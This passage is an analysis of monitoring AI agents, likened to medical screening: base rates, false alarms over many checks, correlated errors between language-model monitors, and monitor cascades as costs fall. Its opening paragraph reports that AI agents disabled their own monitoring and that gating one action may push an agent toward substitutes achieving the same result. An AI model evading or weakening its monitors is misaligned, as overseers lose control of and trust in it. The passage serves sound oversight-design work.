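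Agents may also change their behaviour in response to a check. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that agents weakened OpenAI's internal monitoring while carrying out tasks. The closest medical parallel comes from a hospital where doctors prescribed more imipenem after it began to require approval for cephalosporins. An operator who tightens the rules for one kind of action should look for an increase in other actions that achieve the same result. Test results from before the change may no longer apply.

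Medical researchers can usually estimate how common a disease is among the people they test, but the base rate of harmful actions by an AI agent is unknown and can shift whenever a company updates the agent or gives it different work. With the costs assumed here, a gate on irreversible actions is worthwhile if more than about 1 action in 52,000 is harmful. To be 95% confident that the rate is lower than that, an operator would have to check about 156,000 randomly chosen actions and find nothing harmful. Most operators will have to decide without this evidence. When an unnecessary gate costs a few cents per action and a missing one could lead to the loss of a database, it makes sense to assume the rate is high enough to justify the gate.

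Agents are also checked far more often than patients. A patient usually has one HIV screening test, so a false alarm rate of 0.16% is very low. If the same person took 200 such tests with independent errors, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 27%. Agents face that many checks in a single task, so a monitor needs a much lower false alarm rate than a medical test to cause the same disruption.

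Correlated errors are also likely to be a worse problem for AI monitors than for HIV tests. HIV laboratories can choose tests that detect different molecules, but monitors built from language models are all given much the same text. Models from different companies have also learned from similar material, so a second model may be less independent of the first than it appears. It is also harder to establish whether a monitor was right. A laboratory can look for the virus itself, but whether an agent was authorised to delete a folder may depend on what its user meant.

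An agent's operator has some advantages over a doctor. An operator who has kept complete records can run a new monitor over millions of past actions in a few days and compare its verdicts with the old monitor's, whereas a hospital can't retest last year's patients as they were then. The operator can also try a command on a copy of the system first, which no doctor can do with a patient. Researchers could use the recorded actions to measure how often monitors make the same errors, on a scale that medical studies rarely reach, at least for harmless actions.

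### What falling prices change

The cost figures in this comparison will soon be out of date. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), written for the research group Epoch AI, estimates that the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls 13-fold a year. The benchmarks cover mathematics, science and games, not monitoring, so the price of monitoring could fall at a different rate.

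Roodman and Bye find that the price of a new level of performance falls by 66% a quarter at first and by 32% a quarter two years later. This matters for the order of two monitors because the ordering rule for lung-clot tests depends on the ratio of the two costs, which would stay the same only if both prices fell at the same rate. If a strong new monitor costs 100 times as much as a small one with two-year-old abilities, the ratio falls to about 50 after three months. The small monitor should still go first, but running it first saves less and less.

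Suppose Monitor 1 from the beginning of the comparison costs a tenth of a cent per action and Monitor 2 costs 10 cents. Over 100,000 actions, using Monitor 2 only on Monitor 1's alarms saves about $9,400 but misses ten more harmful actions than using Monitor 2 on everything. If prices fell 13-fold each year, the saving would shrink to about $720 after one year and $56 after two, and few operators would accept ten more misses to save $56.

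However, Monitor 1 also removes about 950 of Monitor 2's false alarms. At $20 each, these would cost $19,000 in people's time, which cheaper models would not reduce. Cheaper models therefore weaken the case for a first check that only saves computing, but not the case for requiring two alarms before anyone blocks an action or interrupts a person. In a chain of monitors that ends with people, human attention will make up a growing share of the cost, so it becomes worthwhile to add more automated checking just before people get involved.

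Longer tasks offset the savings. The cost of rereading everything at each step grows with the square of the task's length, so a task 3.6 times as long cancels a year's fall in price. Capacity can also be a limit. Hall and Thompson report that during the Hugging Face investigation, METR's team had to ask OpenAI to raise its allowance from 40 million tokens a minute to 400 million.

Faster models could also make it possible to move a check earlier. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, OpenAI said lower delay could eventually let its internal reviewer check actions before they run. That would help most with irreversible harm. But the reviewer would no longer see the results of an action, which are part of why it judges well, so its sensitivity would have to be measured again for checks made before an action.
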